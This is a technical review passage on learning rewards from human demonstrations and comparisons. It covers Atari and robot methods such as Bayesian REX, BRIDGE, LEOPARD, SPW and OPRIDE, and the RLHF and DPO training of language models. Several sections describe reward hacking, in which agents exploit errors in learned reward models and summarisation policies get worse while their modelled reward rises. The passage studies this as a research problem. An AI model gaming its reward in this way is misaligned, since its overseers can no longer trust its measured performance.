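If the fault appears only when an agent optimises the reward, labelling what that agent does can fix it, but does not always. In the 2018 Atari work, continued labelling prevented lasting reward hacking. Tien and colleagues tried a version with 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and briefly retrained the reward model and the policy. Even with the smallest starting set, that would be 445 new labels per round and more than 22,000 in all, but the policy still performed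 poorly.

They describe the experiment as preliminary. It also started from a reward model and a policy that had already gone wrong, whereas in the Atari work the labels arrived while both were still developing. The result shows that fresh comparisons can fail even in large numbers, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

Another approach is to keep the agent close to behaviour the reward model has seen. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the original runs from the new policy's runs and penalised the agent for behaviour that looked unfamiliar. Performance got worse because the agent found ways to exploit the second network as well.

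### Showing the model more kinds of failure

A wider range of bad behaviour in the original data might prevent the fault. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue this in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* for general-purpose reward models that score videos of real robots. Three such models agreed with human ratings on 72% to 77% of pairs for simple tasks, such as picking up and placing an object, but on only 52% to 62% for tasks with tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl that the robot had been told to avoid, yet all three models kept raising the reward.

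Tian, Wu and Bajcsy blame a shortage of recorded failures, which robotics datasets often filter out. One of the models trains on artificial failures, made by shuffling or altering successful recordings, but they argue these don't resemble the mistakes robots make. D-REX's bad runs are more realistic because the noisy clone actually carries them out, but they all come from the same kind of disturbance.

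The team then gave examples of failure to one of the models, a prompted GPT-5. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding video of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment rewards for a failed run raised it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The team did not train a policy on the improved rewards, so the gains might not hold when a policy is optimised against those rewards.

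### Asking for a reason

Hwang and colleagues address the ambiguity of the label by having the judge give a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents behaviour. Training then splits each run's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. In the stricter version of the method, the first part has to explain the judge's choice, and the remainder has to be the same for both runs. If the stated reason is size, the reward model then can't explain the choice by a preference for red cubes.

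On the swapped picking task, this version reached 82% accuracy with 1,000 comparisons and 91% with 2,000. With reasons for only a quarter of 1,000 labels, it reached 78%, while a standard model with no reasons reached 54%. Policies trained on the rewards also succeeded more often. However, a program supplied all the reasons, and they were always correct. People would need extra time to give reasons, and the experiments don't measure how much this would offset the benefit of needing fewer comparisons.

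### Using the reward model's uncertainty

Bayesian REX, the method in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, can also show where the rewards it samples disagree. It trains a network to summarise each screen in 64 features, partly from the ranking and partly from tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen. It then freezes the features and samples only their weights, scoring each set of weights by the probability it assigns to the ranking under the Bradley-Terry model. Each demonstration's feature totals are computed once, so testing new weights takes only a few multiplications, and the method can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

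Each sampled reward predicts a return for any policy that someone wants to check. The mean of these predictions can be misleading, so the researchers also report the 5th percentile, a value that 95% of the sampled rewards exceed. They applied both to trained agents and to an idle agent that prolonged the game by doing nothing:

| Game and agent | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
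|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, best partly trained agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| BeamRider, idle agent | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
| Breakout, weakest partly trained agent | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout, idle agent | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370 |

In BeamRider, the idle agent ranked first by the mean, but the 5th percentile revealed the problem. The sampled rewards also correctly ranked four games in which a person played well, played badly, pretended to play while avoiding hits, or steered into enemy fire. This is good evidence that the reward depended on shooting enemies and not just on appearing to play.

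In Breakout, the 5th percentile ranked the idle agent above a weak player and put by far the best agent last. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the ranked demonstrations contained no evidence about breaking the upper rows of bricks. Uncertainty is high for any unfamiliar behaviour, including behaviour that is better than the demonstrations. An agent that avoided uncertain behaviour would be less prone to reward hacking but would also give up much of its chance to beat the demonstrator.

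Combining several reward models makes them more robust to unfamiliar data but leaves blind spots that an agent can exploit, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a study of reward models for human preferences. If all the models learn the same wrong feature, their predictions will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding what to ask a person. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds with misleading clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves, so still water coincides with having stopped at the goal. Their method picks the runs whose ranking would be most informative about the reward, then has a judge sort them. In one task where the agent had to cross lava, the method averaged 17.7 points with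 300 judgments, while a standard model averaged 8.7 with the same number.

The advantage of their method is uncertain. In a test, it failed in 2 of 25 runs, compared with 6 of 25 for the standard method, and they describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also found that the standard model became as consistent as theirs with 1,500 comparisons. More comparisons of the same kind can therefore help, probably when a few runs in the data break the misleading pattern, because a larger sample is more likely to include them.

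The two games that corrected Bayesian REX's predicted return for the idle Breakout agent also corrected the 5th percentile, which rose from −370 to 289 for the best agent and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. The researchers checked the correction on the same agents, so a new agent that optimised the corrected reward might still find another fault in it.

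## Later estimates of how many comparisons demonstrations save

Bayesian REX works out from a ranking how probable each candidate reward is. A year earlier, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had used similar reasoning in DemPref, a method for robots that combines unranked demonstrations with comparisons. The reward is a weighted sum of a few features, and the demonstrations D determine how probable each set of weights w is before anyone answers a question. The program then chooses pairs of runs to show a person and updates the probabilities after each answer c:

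$$P(w \mid D, c_1, \dots, c_k) \propto P(D \mid w) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(c_i \mid w).$$

An ideal comparison halves the set of plausible weights, so demonstrations that make seven-eighths of the weights implausible replace three ideal comparisons. A clumsy demonstration can also make the true weights look implausible, and the person then has to answer extra comparisons to correct the error. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2022) developed the approach further, again with demonstrations first and comparisons second. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to measure or prove how much that order saves, and some reject the order.

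### BRIDGE and its regret bound

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present what they call the first theoretical analysis of cloning followed by comparisons. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, works in rounds. In each round it runs two policies and asks a person which run was better. If s(π) is a policy's expected score under the person's true reward and π\* is the best policy, the regret after T rounds is

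$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ s(\pi^*) - \frac{s(\pi_t^1) + s(\pi_t^2)}{2} \right].$$

If the best policy is worth 10 points and the two policies in a round are worth 8 and 6, that round adds their average shortfall, 3, to the regret. Regret therefore measures how much performance is lost by trying bad policies while learning, which matters on a robot that can break. It reflects the number of comparisons only indirectly. If regret over T rounds grows as C√T, the average per round is C/√T, so the number of rounds needed to reach a given average is proportional to C². Halving C would then reduce the comparisons needed by three-quarters.

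BRIDGE uses the demonstrations as follows:

1. It clones the demonstrator and estimates from the same recordings how the environment responds to each action.
2. It keeps every policy that behaves similarly enough to the clone and discards the rest.
3. In each round it drops candidates that the answers so far have shown to be worse than another candidate. From the rest, it picks the pair about which it is most uncertain.
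4. After the last round it returns the candidate with the highest estimated score.

Similarity here means a small Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two policies that never act at random, the squared distance is the probability that a run reaches a situation where they would choose different actions. Two policies that agree throughout 99 runs out of 100 are therefore √0.01 = 0.1 apart, and the maximum distance is 1. The distance BRIDGE allows shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

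The comparisons only have to tell the remaining candidates apart. BRIDGE assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so two policies with nearly the same feature counts have nearly the same score. Saha, Pacchiano and Lee (2023), whose comparisons-only algorithm BRIDGE extends, had to allow for the largest possible difference in feature counts in every round. Among BRIDGE's candidates the difference is also at most proportional to 1/√n. This leads to the main theorem, which holds with high probability:

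$$R_T \le \tilde{O}\left( \sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}} \right).$$

The symbol Õ hides logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the size of the task. The quantity γ_min is the probability of the rarest thing the demonstrator ever does at a given step. If it happens in one run out of 100, γ_min is 0.01, and 100 demonstrations show it once on average.

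With 1,000 comparisons, this γ_min and the hidden factors set to 1, the two terms are 63 and 71 for 20 demonstrations, 26 and 10 for 1,000, and 3 and 1 for 100,000. The term with the logarithm becomes small only when there are many more demonstrations than comparisons, and few people would record 100,000 demonstrations to avoid making 1,000 comparisons.

Both terms go to zero as n grows, because the clone converges on the demonstrator, whom the theorem assumes to be optimal. Every remaining candidate is then nearly as good as the demonstrator, so it hardly matters which two the program shows. When n is much larger than T, the logarithmic term is roughly T/√n, the same as if candidates were picked arbitrarily. Enough perfect demonstrations therefore make comparisons unnecessary, but the limit is not evidence that they make each comparison more useful.

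Similar candidates are harder to rank, so in one respect each comparison achieves less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers the better of two runs 73% of the time if their scores differ by 1, and 52.5% of the time if they differ by 0.1. A majority vote needs about ten labels to identify the better run with 95% confidence in the first case, and about 1,100 in the second. But choosing the worse run lowers the score by only a tenth as much in the second case, so regret can fall even as the number of labels needed to find the best candidate rises.

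For an environment whose behaviour is known in advance, an appendix claims much stronger results, including regret that stops growing with T when there are enough demonstrations. However, the proof appears to drop a factor of √T. An early step has T inside a square root, but the final line omits it. Restoring it gives the same √T factor as in the main theorem.

### When the demonstrator is poor

The theorem assumes that the demonstrator follows π\*, the best available policy under the same reward that the comparisons reveal. It does not cover a worse demonstrator, and more recordings of such a person can harm learning. As they accumulate, the set of candidates narrows around the demonstrator's own policy until it excludes better ones, which no comparison can then recover. Given thousands of games by the 2018 Breakout tester, BRIDGE would eventually rule out tunnelling. If the best remaining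 candidate scores 5 points less than π\*, every further round adds at least 5 to the regret, which then grows in proportion to T.

So BRIDGE offers no counterpart to the earlier guarantees of outperforming a demonstrator. By assumption, there is nothing left to outperform.

Macuglia and colleagues tested the effect of faults on a 4-by-4 grid by replacing some of the recorded actions with random ones. The table gives the share of policies that remained after filtering, averaged over 100 repetitions:

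| Demonstrations | No faults | 10% random actions | 20% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

Adding more perfect demonstrations kept narrowing the set of candidate policies. When 10% of the actions were random, increasing the number of demonstrations from 80 to 1,000 made almost no difference, and at 20%, even 1,000 demonstrations ruled out less than 5% of the policies. Random errors leave the set wide, so a good policy is likely to stay in it. A consistent fault, such as never tunnelling, would narrow the set around the wrong policy, but this experiment did not test one.

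### BRIDGE in practice

The tests covered two small artificial tasks and two simulated robots:

| Task | Demonstrations | Where the candidate policies came from |
|---|---|---|
| StarMDP, five linked states | 2 runs of 8 steps | all 1,024 possible policies |
| Grid of 16 squares | 10 runs of 10 steps | 500,000 random policies |
| Reacher | 20 runs of 50 steps | the clone with random changes to its network |
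| Ant | 30 runs of 100 steps | the clone with random changes to its network |

In all four tasks, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret, averaged over 20 training runs, than both the clone and a comparisons-only learner. The paper gives regret curves but does not convert them into a number of comparisons saved.

Several choices in the BRIDGE tests make it difficult to convert demonstrations into a number of comparisons saved. On the grid, BRIDGE searched fewer than 50 policies close to the clone, while the comparisons-only learner searched the same policies plus enough random ones to make 1,000. On the robots, both learners chose from altered copies of the clone, some changed slightly and some heavily, but BRIDGE first removed those that behaved least like the clone. The comparisons-only learner therefore benefited from the demonstrations too, and the tests mainly show that a short list of good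 candidates is easier to search than a long list that includes many bad ones. A learner that started without demonstrations might have needed far more comparisons, or might never have found a good policy.

The measured regret also differs from the regret in the theorem because it counts only the shortfall of the policy that the learner currently rates best, and leaves out the shortfall of the inferior policies shown for comparison. On the robots, the program compared the policy it currently rated best with a random candidate, because this worked slightly better than choosing the most uncertain pair. It collected ten labels per pair, so 200 rounds would use 2,000 labels.

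The distance limit in the tests cannot have come from the theorem. For the grid at 95% confidence, the formula needs almost two million demonstrations to give a limit below 1, and a limit of 1 or more excludes no policies. Yet in the main test, ten demonstrations cut 500,000 policies to fewer than 50. Someone therefore has to choose the limit. On Reacher, a loose limit made BRIDGE perform much like the comparisons-only learner, while a very tight one excluded the good policies and left regret that no number of comparisons could remove. Choosing well requires some idea of how far to trust the demonstrator, which is hard to judge without knowing the true reward.

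The choice of features matters at least as much. On Reacher, both learners did much better with features copied from the terms of the true reward than with general features, such as the average position and action. The general features could not represent the penalty for harsh movements, so some policies that differed only in harshness looked identical to the learner no matter how many comparisons it received.

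### One loss for every kind of data

BRIDGE stops using the demonstrations, except for what they reveal about the environment, before it asks for the first comparison. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object to training in that order. (This is not the Brown who developed T-REX.) A reward model that learns first from demonstrations and then from comparisons may forget anything that appears only in the demonstrations. It may also have failed to learn that information in the first stage, if strong regularisation limited its learning or the agent explored too little. In Seaquest, recordings could teach the model that surfacing for air is good, but if all the later comparisons are between clips of shooting, the model may forget this because the comparisons don't reinforce it.

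They cite the 2018 Atari agent as an example of this order, but it fits only partly, because it kept training on its demonstrations and automatic labels to the end.

Their own method, LEOPARD, trains the reward model on all the data at every stage. It treats each item of feedback as an ordering of runs. A comparison orders two clips. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done, deliberately bad demonstrations rank below it, and any ranking among the demonstrations adds further order. For each run in an ordering, the model has to pick that run out of a set that contains it and everything ranked below it. Leaving out a constant for how reliable the judge is, the probability is

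$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k < \tau_i} e^{R(\tau_k)}},$$

where R is the total modelled reward of a run. With only two runs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose two ranked demonstrations have totals of 2 and 1, and a run by the agent has 0. The probability for the better demonstration is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67, and for the other it is 2.72/(2.72 + 1) = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.67 − log 0.73 = 0.72. Training lowers it by spreading the three totals further apart, and a second term in the loss keeps the reward from jumping between neighbouring steps.

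Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that if the total loss is below log 2, or 0.69, the model ranks every ordered pair correctly. The guarantee is modest because the loss is a sum over all the data. With 1,000 comparisons, the average loss per comparison would have to be under 0.0007, which is impossible when some labels contradict each other.

LEOPARD ranks demonstrations above the agent's runs, and it keeps adding the agent's latest runs below the demonstrations. Like the automatic labels of 2018, these rankings are wrong once the agent plays better than the demonstrator. The comparisons cannot directly correct the rankings, because they only pair the agent's clips with each other. In the tests, programs trained on the true reward supplied the good demonstrations, so the agent had little room to outperform them.

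### Half demonstrations, half comparisons

LEOPARD's tests come closer than BRIDGE's to measuring how many comparisons a demonstration is worth. For each of four tasks, the team found how many comparisons LEOPARD needed to do moderately well without demonstrations, and how many demonstrations it needed without comparisons. They then gave it half of each together. The table shows the final true return, averaged over 16 training runs. In Cliff Walking, the agent must cross a grid without stepping off a cliff, and in Lunar Lander it must land a spacecraft. The last two rows show results for a standard maximum entropy IRL method, using the best settings the team tried for each task.

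| Method and data | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD, good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
| IRL, good demonstrations | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
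| IRL, then comparisons, half of each | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

Replacing half the comparisons with half the demonstrations did not lower LEOPARD's average in any task, so in this sense demonstrations halved the number of comparisons. But the team had chosen the amounts so that either kind of data would be enough alone. If the two are interchangeable, a half-and-half mixture should do about as well as either. The mixture would have to beat both to show that demonstrations do more than replace comparisons. It did in HalfCheetah and Cliff Walking, but its lead over demonstrations alone was less than one standard error. In Lunar Lander and Ant, demonstrations alone scored higher than the mixture. The team describes the results as mixed and noisy.

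The amounts were also badly matched in Cliff Walking. An agent there loses a point per step for 250 steps unless it reaches the goal, so a score of −252 means that it learned almost nothing from comparisons alone. The average score rose from 580 with demonstrations alone to 670 with the mixture, but the team had excluded extreme failures from both averages, three of 16 runs with demonstrations alone and two of 16 with the mixture.

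The evidence for forgetting is stronger. The IRL method did worse in all four tasks when half its demonstrations were replaced with later training on comparisons, and its performance collapsed in Lunar Lander and Ant. Having fewer demonstrations may account for part of the loss, but LEOPARD also had half as many and lost far less. With the mixture, LEOPARD beat both this two-stage training and a method that adds comparisons to adversarial imitation by a wide margin in every task. Its advantage includes the rankings of the demonstrations, which neither of the other methods could use.

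Bad demonstrations, which came from agents trained to minimize the true return, helped in Cliff Walking but hurt in HalfCheetah and Ant. A cheetah sprinting backwards looks so different from an ordinary learner's clumsy running that the reward model can tell the two apart without learning anything useful. Within a fixed budget, each bad demonstration also takes the place of a better one.

### Using a demonstration to interpret a comparison

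Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a demonstration to work out which steps of a clip earned the annotator's approval. For each step, their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance d between them. The step's weight is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/\kappa}},$$

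where κ controls how sharply the weights differ. With κ = 0.7, which worked best, two steps at distances of 0 and 1 receive 81% and 19% of the weight. The Bradley-Terry model then compares weighted sums of rewards, so a label mostly changes the reward of steps that resemble the demonstration. Without the weights, the learned reward was almost flat within each clip.

They tested SPW on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as closing a box. The agent learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and could not try anything out. It had one demonstration and 100 or 200 synthetic labels. These are success rates averaged over the eight tasks:

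| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, comparisons only | 45% | 42% |
| Best other comparisons-only method | 54% | 56% |
| Clone first, then comparisons | 42% | 41% |
| Reward model pretrained on the demonstration, then comparisons | 30% | 31% |
| Extra labels that rank the demonstration above other runs | 47% | 45% |
| SPW | 62% | 69% |

With one demonstration and 100 labels, SPW outperformed every method that had 200 labels and no demonstration. This result doesn't show what fraction of the labels a demonstration saves, because doubling the labels did not improve the standard reward model, so the number of labels was not what limited it. The two pretraining methods saved no labels. The team suggests that they overfit to the demonstration, which is plausible when there is only one. Neither method fully reproduces the 2018 system, which continued to imitate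 its demonstrations during reinforcement learning.

SPW also did well with 200 labels from people, succeeding 56% of the time at closing the box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole. But its weights could still be misleading, because moments that look nothing like the demonstration get little weight. If an annotator rejects a clip because the robot drops the object, the drop gets little weight even though it is the reason for the label. A good strategy that the demonstrator never used also gets little weight.

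### Ten comparisons

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of comparisons to ten per task without any set of expert demonstrations. The method starts from a large store of recorded behaviour with no rewards, 5% of which comes from a hand-written program with noise added. It trains several reward models and estimates the value of each recorded run under each model. It then requests a comparison between the two runs whose estimated difference in value varies most across the models. It also plans less far ahead where the value estimates vary widely, which reduces the effect of errors in the reward.

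On ten Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE's normalised scores average 67, while a method that picks pairs on which the reward models disagree averages 30. In a separate test on seven tasks that changed only how pairs were chosen, OPRIDE's rule averaged 83, choosing by disagreement averaged 57, and choosing at random averaged 58. Choosing by disagreement between reward models had also been of doubtful use on Atari. It can lead to questions about parts of the task that a good policy would never visit, whereas differences in estimated value are more likely to affect which policy is best.

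Before crediting all this to ten labels, one has to look at what the recordings could teach without any. Yang and colleagues trained the same learner with a reward of zero everywhere:

| Task | Zero reward | Ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 45.4 |
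| Sweep | 29.0 | 78.5 |

In Push, the ten comparisons added almost nothing. The disagreement method scored only 10.6 there, far below a learner with no reward. Learning from fixed recordings normally encourages an agent to stay somewhat close to them, so even a meaningless reward produces a kind of imitation. In Coffee-push and Sweep, the comparisons accounted for most of the difference. Gao, Shi and colleagues had chosen Meta-World because agents can do well with wrong rewards on another popular benchmark. The Push result shows that Meta-World does not always avoid this problem, and their experiments include no zero-reward control.

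OPRIDE's theory bounds the policy's shortfall by the sum of two errors, one that shrinks with the number of recorded runs and another that shrinks with the number of comparisons. More recordings do not reduce the second error, so they cannot fully replace comparisons, whereas in BRIDGE's theorem they can. However, OPRIDE's theory does not require the recordings to come from an optimal demonstrator, only to cover the situations that matter.

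### What counts as a saving

The four studies measure different things, and only the 2018 Atari work accounts for the effort of recording demonstrations. Its claim is that demonstrations typically halve the human time.

| Study | Measure of success | Human time spent demonstrating |
|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | score for a given number of hours | counted |
| Macuglia and colleagues | regret over a number of rounds | not counted |
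| Brown, Ek and Mullins | score with half of each kind of data | not counted |
| Gao, Shi and colleagues | success rate with 100 or 200 labels | not counted |
| Yang and colleagues | score with ten labels | no expert demonstrations; cost of recordings not counted |

The three studies with demonstrations got them from a program that had learned or calculated how to do the task from the true reward. A person would have to steer a robot arm or a four-legged robot by hand, probably slowly and with mistakes that these demonstrations lack.

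The 2018 rate of 4.8 seconds per label allows a rough estimate of the time demonstrations could save. At that rate, 2,000 labels for a BRIDGE run on a robot would take two hours and 40 minutes, so 20 or 30 demonstrations could save more time than they took to record if they replaced a large share of the labels. The 100 labels that separate SPW's two settings would take eight minutes, so one demonstration that saved them would be worth recording if the equipment were already set up, but hardly otherwise. OPRIDE's ten labels would take 48 seconds, so even a demonstration that replaced all of them would be unlikely to save time.

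## Demonstrations followed by comparisons in language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers can therefore treat it as an agent whose policy gives the probability of each next token. A person demonstrates the task by writing a good answer to a prompt, and gives a comparison by choosing between two answers. OpenAI trained its early instruction-following models on demonstrations first and comparisons second, the same order as in the 2018 Atari work. Leike, who worked on the Atari agent, co-led the OpenAI team.

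### The recipe

1. People write answers to a set of prompts, and the program trains a language model to reproduce them. This supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to text.
2. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and people compare or rank them. The program fits a reward model to their judgments with the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. The program trains the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning (PPO) to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

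The third step includes a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. If $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is that model and π is the policy in training, the full reward for answer y to prompt x is

$$R(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The policy that maximises this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the fine-tuned model times $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. With β = 0.05, a value OpenAI used, an answer whose modelled reward is 0.23 higher than a rival's becomes 100 times as likely relative to that rival as it was under the fine-tuned model. Yet that difference in reward corresponds to a predicted probability of only 56% that a judge would prefer the answer. Small errors in the reward can therefore change the policy a great deal.

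### What matches the Atari agent

The order of training, the comparison loss and the use of a clone as the starting policy all match the 2018 system. The biggest difference is that the Atari agent had to learn to interpret the screen from scratch, whereas a language model has trained on hundreds of billions of tokens before it sees any demonstration. Fine-tuning OpenAI's largest model on demonstrations took about 0.13% as much computing as that earlier training. The demonstrations mostly show the model which kinds of text people want, out of the many it can already write. Exploration is also much easier, because any prompt produces an answer that someone can judge.

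The Atari agent kept training on its demonstrations to the end, with a margin term on the recorded examples. The third step of the language recipe doesn't use its demonstrations again. It uses the penalty instead, which keeps the policy close to the clone on every prompt.

The recipe also has no automatic labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), about 28,000 of the 65,000 labels compare a human-written summary with a model's. But a person judged each pair and could prefer the model's summary, whereas the Atari program always labeled the demonstration as better.

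### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The demonstrations were summaries that the posts' own writers had added, about 123,000 after filtering. Judges then compared the models' summaries with the writers' summaries.

After training on comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written originals 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on the demonstrations, and about 70% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on comparisons. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were longer than the originals, and correcting for length reduced its figure to about 65%.

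So a learned reward did help these models outperform their demonstrators, but the demonstrators were not experts. Only 23% of the original summaries got the top mark for overall quality, compared with 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's. In a separate test on news articles, judges preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written highlights that served as its reference summary. T5, a model trained only to imitate such highlights, scored 5.92 out of 7, while the highlights scored 5.54. A model can therefore sometimes beat the average human text without a learned reward. Imitation may be enough when the most likely wording avoids individual writers' mistakes.

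*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a less favourable result for a model trained on comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT beat human summaries only 35% of the time. The paper's best method, which fine-tuned a model on summaries revised in response to written feedback, beat them 51% of the time, or about even. The InstructGPT result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because InstructGPT was a general assistant rather than a specialist in summaries, but it shows that training on comparisons does not guarantee better answers than people write.

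Much of the improvement on Reddit may have come from choosing better among summaries that the model fine-tuned on demonstrations could already write. Stiennon and colleagues also sampled many summaries from this model and kept the one with the highest modelled reward, which requires no reinforcement learning. When this method and PPO reached the same average modelled reward, judges rated their summaries about equally good.

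### Too much optimisation

To test how far they could trust the reward model, the team trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with weaker and weaker penalties. Judges compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Quality rose at first, then fell while the reward model predicted further improvement. Under the strongest optimisation, the modelled reward was negatively correlated with human preferences.

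This is the same kind of reward hacking as in the Atari tests with frozen reward models. Fresh labels prevented lasting failures on Atari, whereas the training method for language models relies more on the penalty. The team did collect new comparisons as its models improved, but in large batches between training runs.

The penalty also limits how far a policy can improve on its clone, but if it is too weak, the policy exploits errors in the reward model. The right strength depends on the reward model's accuracy, which rose by only about 1.1 percentage points when the number of comparisons doubled.

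Text comparisons also took much longer than Atari ones. Labelling the training set took thousands of hours. If the total was at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took an average of nearly two minutes or more. At the Atari rate of 4.8 seconds, the same number of comparisons would have taken 86 hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required similar effort on high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford. Their result therefore doesn't show which kind of data makes better use of people's time.

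### InstructGPT and rankings of several answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a wide range of tasks, such as writing stories and answering questions. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. The training data contained 12,725 demonstrations, as well as rankings for 33,207 prompts. Some of the demonstrations were variations that a program had assembled from the same written instruction, so people wrote fewer than 12,725 separate examples.

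For each ranked prompt, a labeller put between four and nine answers in order. A ranking of K answers implies a comparison for every pair, or

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}.$$

Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the full set contained between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

As with T-REX's ranked games, the comparisons between neighbouring answers in a ranking imply the rest. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because it trained on each answer up to eight times, once for every pair containing it. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. Ranking saves reading time, since a labeller reads nine answers instead of the 72 in 36 separate pairs. However, the 36 comparisons from one ranking are not 36 separate pieces of evidence.

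Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They preferred it to a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations 73% of the time, which is a more useful figure for judging the comparisons. However, InstructGPT had much more human data, so the 73% doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of effort than additional demonstrations. The labellers also didn't compare InstructGPT's answers with human-written ones, so these tests don't show whether it outperformed its demonstrators.

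Neither OpenAI team trained a version of its model on comparisons without demonstrations. Their results support combining the two, but they don't measure how many comparisons the demonstrations saved.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, come closest to measuring how the mix of demonstrations and comparisons affects performance. They held the total number of examples at fixed values between 100 and 20,000, and varied the share that were demonstrations from none to all. They did more than 1,000 training runs, covering summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

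They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

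where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the change in an answer's log-probability, times β, as its reward. Both logarithms start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.63.

Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but with more examples, the best mixtures contained mostly comparisons. Once a model had some demonstrations, thousands more added little. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons did about as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons.

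Leaving out demonstrations hurt results, especially in mathematics. With a budget of 10,000 examples, using 10% or less for demonstrations improved results on mathematics by 15% to 20%. The untrained model often gave a bare answer without working. Training on comparisons alone produced some step-by-step reasoning, but the model didn't learn the required format or get many more answers right.

This resembles Montezuma's Revenge, where the Atari agent almost never reached a reward without demonstrations, but the cause is different. The answers in the mathematics data already showed the working, but Raghavendra and colleagues think DPO penalised the model for moving so far from its usual style. Reducing the penalty helped only slightly, whereas a few demonstrations gave DPO a better starting point.

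The team cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison, so the two cost roughly the same. Under most of the price ratios they tried, it was best to buy a few demonstrations and then spend the rest of the budget on comparisons.

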